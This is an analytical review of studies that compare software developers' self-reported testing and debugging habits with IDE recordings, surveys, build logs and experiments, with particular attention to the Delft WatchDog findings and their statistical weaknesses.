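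The studies also differ on what developers did in test files. In the 2015 field study, developers spent 77 percent of their time in test files reading and the rest typing. Levaja's users typed for most of that time. In the 2019 data, reading took up 97 percent of the time in both test and production files. Beller and colleagues did not discuss the jump from 77 percent. It matters for the comparison with the estimates because, if almost all of the recorded time is reading, the test share depends very little on how much test code a developer wrote.

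### Why developers might overestimate

In 2015, the researchers suggested a psychological reason why developers overestimate the time they spend testing. People do not usually think of testing as fun, and it is destructive by nature, since the aim is to make the program fail. In a later talk, Andy Zaidman, one of the Delft researchers, compared writing production code to cooking and testing to doing the dishes (Zaidman, 2022). He said that people enjoy cooking more, which could explain the overestimate, but he called this an assumption.

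The 2019 paper puts more weight on research into how people judge durations. Beller and colleagues cite evidence that engineers tend to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. Testing is the smaller task in most projects, so we would expect developers to overestimate it. They add that people misremember how long earlier tasks took, and estimate much better when they have written records of their past predictions. This was one reason for giving WatchDog's users reports about themselves.

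The differences between IDEs help a little in choosing between these explanations. If developers overestimated mainly because they dislike testing, Android Studio users should have overestimated too, unless they enjoy it. Task size fits the data better. Android Studio users spent half of their recorded time on tests, so testing was not their smaller task, and they did not overestimate it. But a simpler explanation fits the same facts. If developers' estimates are only weakly related to their recorded shares, groups with a low share will overestimate on average and groups with a high share will underestimate. Across the three IDEs, the group with the highest recorded share even gave the lowest estimate.

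### Claims about JUnit and test-driven development

The data confirmed 43 percent of developers' claims to have JUnit tests, and 73 percent in the normalised sample, where there was more data to check them against. The researchers called the developers of the confirmed projects "truth tellers", which unfortunately implies that the others were lying.

Levaja also found tests in 73 percent of the IntelliJ projects whose developers had claimed them. He detected JUnit tests in some other projects whose developers had not claimed any, and thought these developers might not have known the tests existed. So a survey answer could be wrong whether or not it claimed tests.

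Claims about test-driven development matched the logs much less often. In the 2019 study, developers said they used it in 574 projects, but Beller and colleagues found matching behaviour in only 47 of them, about 8 percent. Their discussion gives 12 percent, but that figure is from 2015, when 12 of 93 such projects matched. The gap between answers and behaviour remained stark in the normalised sample, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain it.

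The researchers confirmed a claim if some of the developer's work matched the pattern, so the confirmed claims were often true only in a very limited sense. Of all 2,443 developers, 43 had sessions that matched the strict pattern. One developer followed it in more than a fifth of their work, and 35 followed it in less than 5 percent. The lenient pattern matched sessions from 136 developers, 16 of whom followed it in more than a fifth of their work.

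No developer used test-driven development all the time. In the 2015 field study, the developer who used it most had one session in which 69 percent of the work fitted the pattern, but most of their other sessions contained none. Let's Developer, a YouTube channel that teaches programming in this style, had a project that ranked second among all WatchDog users for test-driven development in June 2017. It followed the method for 37 percent of its changes.

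Developers who used the method tended to be more experienced. More than half of the 43 who matched the strict pattern had been programming for seven to ten years, while most WatchDog users had programmed for less than three. In the normalised sample, where very experienced developers make up about a third, 6 percent matched the strict pattern and 22 percent the lenient one. Of Levaja's 33 users, none matched the strict pattern and four matched the lenient one.

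The registration form did not ask how often developers used the method, so someone who followed it once a month could honestly answer yes. But the recordings show that almost none of the developers who started their test runs in the IDE routinely worked test-first.

### What the researchers concluded about survey answers

In 2015, Beller and colleagues wrote that "observed behavior often contradicted survey answers", which led them to doubt unchecked answers. In their advice to other researchers, they wrote without qualification that developers' answers did not match their behaviour in practice.

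Four years later, Beller and colleagues repeated the doubt in milder terms, saying that the answers "only partially matched" what developers did. They acknowledged that normalising the data had made the answers more credible, though a considerable mismatch remained. They recommended triangulation, which means checking one kind of evidence against another, such as a survey against recordings from the IDE. Levaja, by contrast, had found that his IntelliJ users' answers mostly agreed with their behaviour.

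The milder wording fits the evidence better. When the researchers had enough sessions to check, most claims to have JUnit tests were true, but most claims to practise test-driven development were not. The time estimates fall between the two in accuracy, and the result depends on the IDE and the method of averaging. A developer's answer can help a researcher learn whether a project has any tests, but it is much less useful for learning how much testing is done.

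In a 2021 review of Beller and colleagues' work, Greg Wilson considered the gap in the time estimates the most important result. He argued that it is pointless to tell people to test more if they think they already test enough. He also warned that studies of whether testing improves software will give the wrong answer if they rely on systematically skewed self-reports. Researchers cannot correct the estimates by dividing them all by the same factor, because students overestimated by a factor of about three, Eclipse users by a factor of less than two, and Android Studio users underestimated.

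## How far the measured gap can be trusted

A gap between estimates and recordings could come from developers' mistakes, a badly designed question, an incomplete recording or an odd way of averaging. Beller and colleagues discuss many of these problems in their 2019 paper and argue that the biases in their sample would, if anything, make developers look more diligent than they are. That is a reasonable defence of the low recorded share, but it doesn't cover the estimates, which could be too high for separate reasons.

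### The slider's starting position

The slider on the registration form started at 50 percent, and the median answer in 2019 was exactly 50, so many people may have left it roughly where it was. Beller and colleagues reply that having to move it before going on forced users to think about how they divided their time. But someone in a hurry could drag it away and back without thinking. Even a careful developer may adjust too little from a given starting point, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

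The slider would have to pull answers very strongly towards the middle to explain the whole gap. Eclipse users spent an average of 27 percent of their recorded time on testing and estimated 44 percent. If they knew their true share, the slider must have moved their average answer 17 of the 23 points between 27 and 50 percent, or about three quarters of the way to the middle.

The students' estimates did not cluster around the middle either. In the pilot by Beller and colleagues, their median estimate was 25 percent and only about one in twenty was above 44 percent, though the paper does not describe the form the students filled in. There were few Android Studio users, but their average estimate was also low, at 27 percent.

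The slider probably raised some of the answers and may account for part of the gap. A random starting position would have shown how large that part is.

### Forecasts and recollections

Developers gave their estimates when they registered a project, before the recording began. Beller and colleagues treat the estimates as predictions and cite a review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen of research on how people predict how long tasks will take. When people in those studies gave a range they were 90 percent sure of, the true duration fell outside it in more than 60 percent of cases.

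This makes the errors of WatchDog's users unsurprising, but it also changes what the errors mean. The well-known version of the result, that developers think they test half of the time, describes people who spent a quarter of their time on tests and believe it was half. Many of the developers in the study may instead have planned to spend half their time on tests and then not done so.

Willems asked for recollections instead. He interviewed his nine developers after the monitoring had ended and showed them their results only once they had given their estimates. Six of them worked at one company and had recorded test shares between 0 and 10 percent, and all six estimates were within 9 points. The other three were more varied:

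| Developer | Estimated from memory | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Company B | 50% | 67% |
| Company C | 30% | 19% |
| Open-source project | 30% | 29.5% |

Nobody in this group mistook a quarter for a half. But nine developers is a very small sample, and an error of 9 points is large for someone whose true share is at most 10 percent.

The same interviews also show that developers' estimates can be wrong even in hindsight. Willems asked the developers how much of their time with code they had spent reading rather than writing. The open-source developer estimated 85 percent, but his recorded figure was 45 percent. He explained that he tidies up whatever code he reads and had forgotten to allow for this. The developer at company C estimated 80 percent, against a recorded 51 percent, and could not explain the difference.

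Projects alternate between production work and testing, so a forecast can also look wrong because the recording stopped too early. If someone installs the plugin at the start of a project and removes it after three weeks, WatchDog may miss the testing phase that the estimate included. Short recordings would then make estimates look too high, rather than only adding random error. The normalised sample somewhat eases this concern, because its users all supplied at least 88 sessions and had nearly the same recorded share as the average project.

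The objection about forecasts therefore stands. The researchers could have met it by asking the same developers again at the end.

### Work outside the IDE

WatchDog could not see tests that developers ran from the command line or on a CI server, which is a serious problem for any claim about how often developers run tests. Beller and colleagues argue that CI cannot fully explain the low numbers, because a CI server takes about 20 minutes on average to return a result that the IDE usually gives within seconds. But they have no record of which tests their own users ran outside the IDE.

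Unseen test runs matter much less for the gap. They don't change the test share, which includes only the time developers spend reading and typing code.

Reading, editing or planning outside the IDE could change the measured gap. Beller and colleagues assume that this work divides between tests and production code in the same ratio as work in the IDE, and say they have no indication that designing tests takes more time at a whiteboard. They have no evidence for the assumption. But suppose an Eclipse user records 100 hours in the IDE, 27 of them on tests. To raise her share to 44 percent, she would need to do another 30 hours of test work outside the IDE and no production work there, which seems unlikely for most people.

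A broader definition of testing would explain the gap more easily. If the same Eclipse user spent 17 of her 73 hours on production code making repairs after failed tests, and counted those repairs as testing, as Brooks did, her estimate of 44 percent would be right by her own definition. The wording of the form probably discouraged this, but the researchers did not ask developers afterwards what they had counted.

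### Volunteers who knew about the recording

The Delft group advertised WatchDog's reports on testing to attract people interested in the subject. Fowler and Heinemeier Hansson raised this possible bias when they read the 2015 paper. Beller and colleagues accept it and reason that developers in general probably test even less than the volunteers.

That may be true of the recorded share, but the gap could be off in either direction. People who care about testing may do more of it, but they may also see themselves as thorough testers and set the slider higher. Developers with no interest in testing might test very little and know it, as the six at Willems's first company did.

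FeedBag++, which collected the Visual Studio data, had no testing theme, yet its users had the same recorded share of testing as Eclipse users. The theme may therefore not have raised the recorded share much, although the Visual Studio group was only 55 people working in another programming language. They didn't estimate how much they tested, so the data can't show whether the theme affected the gap.

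The volunteers also knew that a program was recording them, which may have changed how they behaved (the Hawthorne effect). Beller and colleagues checked how much attention users paid to their figures by counting how often those users opened the statistics view in Eclipse. Only 192 of 2,200 users ever opened it, in 1 percent of the sessions where they could have, and the median user kept it open for 2.4 minutes in total. The researchers add that developers might change their habits for a day but are unlikely to do so for several months.

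Neither reply is complete. A developer can remember the recorder without opening the view, and the count leaves out visits to the project reports on the website. Many users also supplied only a handful of sessions, so the argument about months doesn't apply to them. But the effect would most likely lead people to test more than usual, which would raise the recorded share and make the gap smaller, so it is a poor explanation for an overestimate.

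### A few heavy users

Beller and colleagues write that 10 percent of their users contributed 80 percent of the data. The number they give, 378 of 2,443, is 15 percent, but users' contributions were very unequal either way.

In 2015, Beller and colleagues saw no need to correct for this. They wrote that the distribution of sessions did not follow a power law, in which a few cases dwarf all the others, because a statistical test had failed to reject one. But failing to reject a power law is not evidence against it, and a small group can dominate the data under other distributions too.

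Four years later, Beller and colleagues drew the normalised sample, which was a much better answer. It confirms the recorded share for the average project, but they give no average estimate for its 181 users, so they never recalculated the gap for the people they had observed longest. That comparison would have been the most informative in the study.

### Recalculating the gap

The published overestimates of "twofold" in 2015 and "nearly twofold" in 2019 come from different kinds of average. The table puts them beside two other comparisons. The ratios are calculated from the published percentages, except for 1.75, which the researchers report.

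| Comparison | Estimated | Recorded | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse 2015, by hours | 48% | 25% | 23 points | 1.9 |
| Eclipse 2015, per project | 37% | 23% | 14 points | 1.6 |
| All IDEs 2019, per project | 49% | 28% | 21 points | 1.75 |
| Eclipse 2019, per project | 44% | 27% | 17 points | 1.6 |

The overall estimate of 49 percent for 2019 is too high to be an average of the estimates by IDE. It may come from all 2,291 survey responses, including those of people who registered and then barely used the plugin, but this is a guess, because Beller and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the estimates by IDE are right, the overall estimate should be at most 44 percent. That is no more than 16 points above the recorded 28 percent, and no more than 1.6 times as high.

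The "quarter" in the two papers also comes from different measures. The earlier figure is the pooled share, which had fallen from 25 to 11 percent by 2019, and the researchers took the later figure from the average project and the normalised sample. The added IDEs don't explain the fall, because the pooled share for Eclipse alone was 10.7 percent. The later data include the earlier recordings, so the new Eclipse recordings must have an even lower share. Over the same period, the share for the average Eclipse project rose from 23 to 27 percent.

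The average per project was the more stable measure. Using it, both papers found that Eclipse users overestimated how much they test by a factor of about 1.6, or 14 to 17 percentage points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because the second dataset contains the first. The researchers gave no margin of error for the gap.

### Which projects the averages cover

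In 2019, Beller and colleagues found test activity in only 43 percent of the projects, so the other 57 percent had a test share of zero. For the average across all projects to be 28 percent, the projects with test activity would have to average about 65 percent (28 / 0.43). This is hard to believe when only 11 percent of all recorded hours went to tests.

The published average testing share of 51 percent for Android Studio cannot be an average over all projects, because only 28 percent of the projects there showed any test activity. Even if the developers of those projects had worked on nothing but tests, the average over all projects would be 28 percent. The IntelliJ figures have the same problem, with test activity in 26 percent of the projects and an average share of 38 percent. But one of the IntelliJ percentages may be a misprint, because the researchers also report runnable tests in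 88 of the 212 projects, which is 42 percent.

The averages must therefore leave out many projects that had no test activity. The comparison of estimates with recordings includes only 67 of the 212 IntelliJ projects and 20 of the 178 in Android Studio. Some omissions are unavoidable, because if a developer registered a project and never opened a Java file in it, it has no recorded time to divide between tests and production code. But Beller and colleagues do not explain how they chose the projects, and a rule that dropped developers who wrote production code and no tests would have removed some of the largest overestimates.

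If the 28 percent covers only projects with test activity, the average over all registered projects is 0.43 × 28, or 12 percent. The true average for projects with real work probably lies between 12 and 28 percent. The normalised sample's average of 26 percent is more reliable in this respect. Its developers showed test activity in 59 percent of the projects, so an average of 26 percent over all projects would require about 45 percent in the projects with test activity, which is high but possible.

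This uncertainty could widen the gap by lowering the recorded share, whereas the correction to the overall estimate narrows it. The evidence supports the conclusion that Eclipse users overestimate how much they test, but it doesn't establish by what factor. It doesn't clearly support that conclusion for users of the other IDEs.

### Errors in the published figures

The 2019 paper keeps at least one other figure from 2015 besides the 65 percent failure rate and the figure of 12 percent for confirmed claims to practise test-driven development. In one place it gives the length of the study as five months, although the study lasted two and a half years. It also reports that 136 developers matched the lenient pattern for test-driven development, but its figures for the four IDEs add up to 66. None of these slips changes the gap, but they are a reason to recalculate a percentage before repeating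 it.

The swapped labels for test and production code were a more serious error. They reversed a finding. Peer reviewers missed the error, and the group's own checks, in which the researchers ran short staged programming sessions through the whole system, did not catch it either.

The evidence for WatchDog's recording is better than the evidence for the analysis. Willems recorded the screens of two students and took notes while each programmed for 45 minutes, then compared his own list of intervals with WatchDog's. In the first session, 3 of 27 intervals differed. Two differed because the student looked at his phone and WatchDog took 15 seconds to register the break. The third was a three-second interval that Willems had missed. The second session gave roughly the same result. Willems tested only the prototype, but later versions kept its basic method.

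### Why the estimates were too high

The simplest explanation for answers near one half is the folklore that testing takes 50 percent of development time. A developer who has never timed herself may repeat a figure from a lecture or a book. Beller and colleagues call the match with Brooks remarkable, but they cannot separate the effect of the folklore from that of the slider, because both would produce answers around 50. Neither explains why students gave a median of 25 percent, even though software engineering students are at least as likely as others to have met Brooks's rule.

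Beller and colleagues base their task-size explanation partly on a study by Hatton, in which developers overestimated small maintenance requests and underestimated large ones. The same bias would raise the test share developers estimate on the slider, even if they remembered too few hours overall. For example, a developer who spent 27 hours on tests and 73 on production code might remember 33 and 42. She would then estimate her test share at 33 / 75, or 44 percent, which is the Eclipse average.

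But Hatton studied separate requests, each with a beginning and an end. Testing is spread over a whole project in pieces of a few minutes, and people may not judge the total the way they judge a single request.

Dislike of testing could have a similar effect if tedious work seems to take longer. In a survey that Beller and colleagues mention, 47 of 379 professionals described tasks such as testing as unproductive. But the researchers did not ask WatchDog's users whether they enjoyed testing, so they could not check whether those who disliked it overestimated more.

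Faulty memory probably also contributes, though it explains why estimates are wrong better than why they err in one direction. The research Beller and colleagues cite on this is mainly about people underestimating how long tasks will take. To overestimate the share of time they spend on tests, developers would have to forget more of their time on production code than of their time on tests, so this explanation also depends on the size of the task.

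The study did not test any of these explanations. Testing them would have required little more than a few extra questions on the form and a second estimate later.

### Whether more testing would have helped

WatchDog did not record how good the resulting software was. Beller and colleagues considered measuring an outcome such as bugs per release, but decided that no single measure would suit all projects. The number of bugs per release may matter little to a team that runs its own cloud server and can replace a faulty release at almost no cost, but it may be the only number that matters to a team whose server is out of reach at a customer's site. Many users were also anonymous, and the researchers expected others to lack the data or refuse to share it.

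The researchers therefore describe their results as free of value judgements, so a low test share is not necessarily bad. They point out that a project that achieves its goals with little testing is better off than one that spends more time on tests for the same result. But Beller and colleagues also suggested in 2015 that the lack of testing might help explain why so much software has bugs, and the later paper repeats the idea. It is plausible, but the study offers no evidence for it, because the researchers did not compare how many bugs projects had with how much they tested.

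For the same reason, nobody can tell from these data whether overestimating does harm. A developer who believes she spends 44 percent of her time on tests but actually spends 27 percent may be neglecting them, or 27 percent may be enough for her project. Hours are also a poor measure of test quality, because a developer can spend an afternoon writing a thorough check of `priceWithTax` or one that passes whatever the function returns. Beller and colleagues recommend detailed studies of a few projects, in which researchers could follow testing effort and an agreed measure of quality over several releases.

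## Surveys, direct observation and build records on developer testing

WatchDog's figures come from one recording method and one set of definitions. Other researchers have asked developers about testing, watched them write tests, counted the tests in public code and searched the logs of CI servers. Most of these studies cover a different part of testing than the IDE logs do, so the numbers are hard to compare directly. The closest replication is a study at a large payments company, where a second group of researchers recorded test runs in the IDE.

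### Survey answers

The share of developers who say they do unit testing varies widely between surveys. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, reported that 79 percent of respondents at Microsoft used unit tests. Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021), in *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, cite an industry survey on agile methods in which 67 percent of 1,112 developers said they did unit testing. In *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing*, 52 percent of 284 participants said they did.

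These surveys reached different people. LaToza and colleagues emailed 1,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and got 187 replies, and developers who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. People who fill in a survey on agile methods probably work in teams that value testing. For the 2023 survey, Straubinger and Fraser of the University of Passau used Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. They screened 600 people and kept the 284 who said they developed software professionally, were working on a software project and wrote code or tests. About 31 percent of the participants were also students, and a quarter lived in Portugal.

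Despite this variation, the surveys and the IDE logs both show that many working developers don't write unit tests, and some developers say so. About four in ten projects in WatchDog's normalised sample showed no test activity, not far from the 48 percent of Prolific participants who did not list unit tests. The comparison is rough because the logs cover projects and the survey covers people, some of whom write other kinds of automated test.

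The answers about time are harder to use. LaToza and colleagues asked developers to divide the past week's work among nine activities, including unit testing, which they described as "ensuring that code is behaving as expected". That description could include clicking through a program by hand. No single activity took up most of a typical developer's week. The researchers expected people to misremember the percentages and trusted them only to show large differences, such as between 10 and 40 percent. The 17-point overestimate by WatchDog's Eclipse users is smaller than that 30-point difference.

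Unit testing was also the only activity whose reported time did not correlate with the time reported for any other. Developers who reported more time writing new code did not report more time testing. This resembles the weak link in the IDE logs between changes to production code and test runs, but it comes from the recollections of only 104 people.

In the Prolific survey, more than 44 percent of participants said they spent less than a fifth of their working hours on testing. This is low given that they could count manual testing, as 56 percent did. The higher estimates on WatchDog's slider are compatible with this result because they cover only time spent on code, while the survey covers the whole working day.

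About 58 percent of the people Straubinger and Fraser surveyed preferred writing code to writing tests. This gives some support to the first step in the Delft group's explanation, which is that developers find testing tedious and therefore overestimate how much of it they do. The survey had no recordings to check the second step. But about 42 percent of participants wanted to test more than they did, and nearly 60 percent said they would if it earned them more recognition. The paper gives the share who wanted to test less as 24 percent in one place and 34 percent in another. The second figure is probably right, because 23 percent (66 people) were content with the amount they did, and the three shares should add up to about 100 percent.

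Around 60 percent thought their project was tested well enough. Only 27 percent of the projects had a specific quality requirement, so many of these people must have relied on their own impression.

### Watching developers write tests

Aniche and colleagues asked 13 professional developers to record their screens and say what they were thinking while they tested a short Java method. The methods came from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used open-source library. One of them, `leftPad`, adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. The recordings totaled a little over eight hours, and the researchers watched each one at least twice.

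The participants knew that their task was to write tests, so the study cannot show how much they would have tested otherwise. They were also unusual volunteers. Aniche recruited them on Twitter by offering a two-hour meeting about software testing, and only 13 of the 94 people who signed up finished the task. The researchers then surveyed 72 other developers to check their observations. In this group, 83 percent chose 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how often they wrote tests.

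The recordings are more useful for understanding what the IDE logs measure. Aniche and colleagues describe three strategies. Some developers derive their tests from the documentation, some from the source code, and others work without a fixed plan. Developers who start from the source code have to read it to find cases worth testing, and WatchDog would record this as time on production code, even though they are reading only to write a test.

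A developer who counts such reading as testing would estimate more testing time than the log records, without misjudging how they spent their time. This could explain part of the estimation gap, but probably not all of it. For the average Eclipse user to have spent 44 percent of her time on tests rather than 27 percent, nearly a quarter of her recorded time on production code would have to be such reading.

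### Tests in repositories and build logs

Researchers can count the tests in public code without asking anybody or installing anything. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* covers 82,447 open-source projects in 48 programming languages and reports test cases in 17 percent of the projects. WatchDog and FeedBag++ also found runnable tests in 17 percent of their projects. The match is a coincidence, because those recorders could detect a test only if the developer touched it while the recorder was running, whereas a repository count includes tests that nobody has opened for years.

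The percentage also depends on which projects are in the sample. Kochhar, Bissyande and colleagues (2013) analysed 20,817 projects in *An empirical study of adoption of software testing in open source projects* and found that projects with tests were larger than those without, so a sample with many small projects will show little testing. Larger teams also had more test cases. The number of test cases had only a weak positive correlation with the number of bugs, as one might expect if large projects have more of both. *Evolution of the Practice of Software Testing in Java Projects* (2023) returned to the subject on the grounds that changing practice can make such conclusions out of date.

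A stored test is evidence only that somebody wrote it. A count of stored tests includes a test for `priceWithTax` added in 2015 whether the team runs it every hour or has forgotten it exists.

Build logs can show whether tests ran. In *Oops, My Tests Broke the Build*, Beller, Gousios and Zaidman (2017) analysed 2,640,825 builds of Java and Ruby projects on Travis CI, a continuous integration service that was free for open-source software. They wrote programs to search the logs for the number of tests that ran and the number that failed.

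Failing tests were the main reason for broken builds, so some developers had submitted code that did not pass its tests. Some developers skip the tests and others run them and see them pass, but the logs cannot show which had happened. Projects can build the same code in several environments, such as different versions of Java, and Beller and colleagues found that this caught 10 percent more failures. A developer can therefore truthfully report that every test passed on her own machine and still break the build.

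The logs also have gaps. When Maven runs tests, it prints the number that passed and failed for each test class. Gradle, another Java build tool, normally prints only the name of the testing step and adds details if something fails, so a researcher may learn very little from the log of a successful run.

More importantly for the comparison with WatchDog, a CI server has no record of what the developer did before submitting the code. A developer who runs the tests twenty times while working and one who never runs them will have build logs that look the same if both submit correct code.

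### Recording test runs at a payments company

*What are the Testing Habits of Developers?* (Blondeau, Etien and colleagues, 2017) examined whether the Delft findings would hold for closed-source commercial software at Worldline, a payment services company with about 7,500 employees. Some of the company's projects took hours to run all of their tests, and the researchers suspected that the wait discouraged people from testing.

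Between April 2016 and March 2017, 32 volunteers at Worldline used a plugin for Eclipse or IntelliJ that recorded each test run, with the names, durations and results of the tests. It did not record typing or reading, because the developers insisted that it not disturb their work. The data therefore measure how often people ran tests but not what share of their time they spent on testing, and they include no estimates by the developers to check.

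Blondeau and colleagues concluded that testing at Worldline was better than they had expected and better than among the Delft group's users. The second conclusion relies on comparing two different kinds of session. They compared 14,686 test sessions at Worldline (459 per developer) with 3,424 sessions in the 2015 field study (71 per developer). A Worldline test session was a single test run, whereas a Delft session was a period with Eclipse open, and most of the 3,424 included no test run.

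The comparable Delft figure is 10,840 test runs, which also appears in the comparison under another name. That is 226 runs for each of the 48 developers included. Worldline's developers still ran about twice as many each, but over ten months rather than four. Many of them took part for only some of those months, so their monthly rate may have been higher than the Delft group's, but the difference is far less than sixfold.

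The failure rates aren't comparable either, because Blondeau and colleagues counted individual tests, while the Delft group counted runs. Blondeau and colleagues report a failure rate of 13 percent at Worldline, against 65 percent in the Delft study, and they looked for an explanation in the company's good habits. But if a developer runs ten tests in one run and one fails, the failure rate is 10 percent by the Worldline method and 100 percent by the Delft method.

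Several findings do agree once the units match:

- **Small runs.** At Worldline, 58 percent of runs contained one test, after the researchers had merged runs that belonged together. The Delft figure was higher, at 87 percent in 2015. In an earlier study by Gligoric and colleagues, which followed 14 developers, most of them students, it was 62 percent.
- **Short runs.** Half of the runs at Worldline finished within three seconds and three quarters within 16. They took longer than the Delft runs, probably because many of the company's tests needed a database.
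- **No preference for quick tests.** Developers did not run slow tests less often, which contradicted the researchers' suspicion about waiting times. In interviews, however, they said that they made an exception for tests that took several minutes.
- **Large differences between people.** The least active participant ran tests 3 times and the most active 2,343 times.

Testing at Worldline also came in bursts. Developers ran tests on a median of 23 days and were in the study for a median of 193 calendar days, which suggests they tested on about one working day in six. On days with any testing, the median was eight runs. Blondeau and colleagues also summarise a study by Amann and colleagues, who recorded 84 professional C# programmers in Visual Studio for 6,300 hours. The programmers used testing tools on slightly more than a quarter of the days. This is higher than the Delft group's 8 percent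 of sessions, as expected, because a developer can open the IDE several times a day and run tests only once. Amann also co-authored the 2019 Delft study, so the two studies are not completely independent.

The most useful result from Worldline is that developers ran only 29 percent of the tests that called code that had changed, and only 37 percent of the tests they did run had anything to do with the change. (The paper's conclusion swaps the two percentages.) The researchers identified the changes by comparing successive versions of the code. The analysis is approximate because it matched test runs to code versions partly by assuming that events within five minutes of each other belonged together, and it inferred the connections between tests and code without running either.

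The 29 percent figure is rough, but it shows how much "I ran the tests" can leave out. Most of the interviewed developers said they chose tests by experience and a sense of what the change might affect. A developer who chooses tests this way could honestly report a successful run and still have missed most of the tests that might have failed.

The volunteers probably tested more than other developers at the company. Blondeau and colleagues interviewed eleven of them and gathered that developers on most of the company's projects tested by hand or left testing until the parts of the product were integrated. The researchers had offered a prize draw to attract people with less interest in testing, but it brought in only four more participants.

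### Rewarding developers for testing

A recorder can also change the behaviour it measures. *Improving Testing Behavior by Gamifying IntelliJ* (Straubinger and Fraser, 2024) describes a plugin designed to do this by giving developers trophies for testing. A developer gets a bronze trophy for executing three tests, silver for 100, gold for 1,000 and platinum for 10,000. The plugin has 27 kinds of achievement, including some for measuring coverage and repairing failed tests.

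In the experiment, 49 people had an hour to complete two methods in a Java class and make sure they worked. Most were students at Passau, and all had passed courses that required unit tests. The researchers mentioned unit tests as one option but did not ask for them. One group had no visible plugin, but a hidden version recorded them. Another group could see the trophies, a third got only reminders to test, and a fourth was told to earn as many trophies as possible.

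| | No visible plugin | Trophies | Reminders only | Told to collect trophies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrote no JUnit tests | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tested by hand in the main program | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average test executions | 10.5 | 22.8 | – | – |
| Average runs with coverage measurement | 0.6 | 4.7 | – | – |

Participants with trophies ran about twice as many tests as those without, and their tests covered more of the code. The trophies changed recorded behaviour for an hour in a computer lab, but the experiment could not show whether the change would last for months or whether experienced developers would care about trophies.

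The result slightly strengthens the concern that WatchDog influenced its users, because WatchDog also gave them feedback on their testing. But it gave no trophies, and any influence would probably have narrowed the gap between their estimated and actual testing.

Two of the eight people told to collect trophies used IntelliJ's automatic test repetition to reach more than 250,000 and more than 1.5 million test executions. The log was accurate, but these counts no longer had much to do with how carefully the two had tested. Straubinger and Fraser left them out of their chart and advised against making the plugin compulsory. People could inflate their counts in the same way wherever they get credit for the number of tests they run.

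Six of the 16 people without visible trophies wrote no unit test, even though they had a small, self-contained task, training in unit testing and instructions to make sure their code worked. Most developers have more code to deal with and less time to think about it, so the low figures in the IDE logs are not surprising.

### How much testing has moved to the CI server

The Delft group was puzzled in 2015 that developers spent a quarter of their time on tests but seldom ran them in the IDE. Beller and colleagues later called this the "testing paradox". Some developers had told the researchers they left running tests to the CI server, and the Travis CI study was partly an attempt to find out whether that was sensible.

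Beller and colleagues concluded that CI was not an adequate substitute for running tests in the IDE. A developer usually can't ask the server to run one particular test, and has to wait for a build to start and finish. This is a good argument against relying on CI for quick feedback, but it doesn't show that developers avoid relying on CI. A developer who wants to get on with other work may not mind the wait.

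In interviews at Worldline, developers said that they started most of their automated tests in the IDE, and only a couple used the command line. But Blondeau and colleagues also observed that developers tended to let the CI server check their changes, so they ran fewer tests locally and more faults reached other developers. They were most likely to leave the slowest tests to the server.

None of these studies measured what percentage of testing has moved from the IDE to the CI server. That would require records of the same developers' test runs in both places for the same code changes. WatchDog recorded only activity in the IDE, the Travis CI study used only server logs, and the Worldline plugin recorded test runs and code versions but not builds.

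Without such records, the Delft group's figure of 8 percent of sessions is a minimum for how often developers' code gets tested, and the true rate could be much higher. The figure is better evidence of how often developers test their code while they are still working on it.

All the recordings of everyday work described here also ended by 2017. If developers have since come to rely more on CI, the figures for test runs will be a poor guide to current practice, even if developers spend about as much time on test code as before.

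## Self-reports checked against records in other programming work

Developers might misjudge their testing because it is dull, a small part of the job, or something they have heard takes half of their time. If they misjudge only testing, they should describe the rest of their work more accurately. To check this, researchers need developers' reports of an activity and records of the same activity, preferably from the same people.

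Random errors in self-reports tend to cancel out in an average, but errors in a consistent direction do not. Suppose five developers each spend 10 hours on a task. If they report 7, 8, 10, 12 and 13 hours, four of them are wrong but their average is right. If they report 12, 13, 13, 13 and 14, their average is 3 hours too high, and asking more people will not correct it. IntelliJ users' errors in estimating their testing were mostly random, while Eclipse users consistently overstated how much they tested.

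### Claims about using a debugger

After the testing studies, the Delft group extended WatchDog to record debugging. A debugger is an IDE tool that pauses a running program at a chosen line so that the developer can inspect its values. For *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (2018), Beller, Spruit and colleagues surveyed 176 developers and recorded 458 WatchDog users for about two months in 2016. Of the developers surveyed, 81 percent said they used their IDE's debugger, but only 29 percent of the recorded users started one.

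Beller and colleagues call this an obvious contradiction but give good reasons to doubt it. The survey and the recordings cover different populations, and people interested in debugging were probably more likely to answer the survey. WatchDog's users could leave at any time, and half took part for six days or less, which is too short to catch everyone who uses a debugger occasionally. All of the 48 most active users, who supplied 90 percent of the sessions, used the debugger at least once. As with the claims to have JUnit tests, much of the contradiction disappears with enough data.

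The questions about particular features allow a fairer comparison, because both groups include only people who use a debugger. Of the 143 respondents who did, 60 percent said they changed variables' values in a paused program, and 60 percent said they set watches, which keep a chosen value on display. Among the 132 recorded debugger users, at most 15 percent did either. Most of these users did set breakpoints and step through code, so the recordings were long enough to catch common habits. The respondents may have tried the advanced features once or twice and ticked "I know and I use", an answer that doesn't show how often they used them.

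Three quarters of the survey respondents also said they used tests to reproduce bugs, and 80 percent said they used them to verify fixes. In the recordings, test runs made up only 0.5 percent of the intervals just before a debugging session, while reading and typing made up 71 percent. This is weak evidence against these claims, because the researchers looked back only 16 seconds. They would have missed a test that failed half a minute before the developer started the debugger.

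One interview suggests that people may also understate a habit they disapprove of. Many programmers debug by adding temporary print statements to their code, which some colleagues regard as primitive. The interviewee was very negative about this method but later conceded that he used it "very rarely". Beller and colleagues suspect that many WatchDog users do the same, but they could not check because the plugin could not record print statements.

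The debugging records also had problems. The longest recorded debugging interval lasted 90.8 hours, presumably because somebody left a program running in the debugger. One user supplied 334 of the 722 hours of recorded debugging, so the researchers' finding that debugging takes 14 percent of active time in the IDE depends heavily on that person's data.

### Forecasts and recollections of AI's effect

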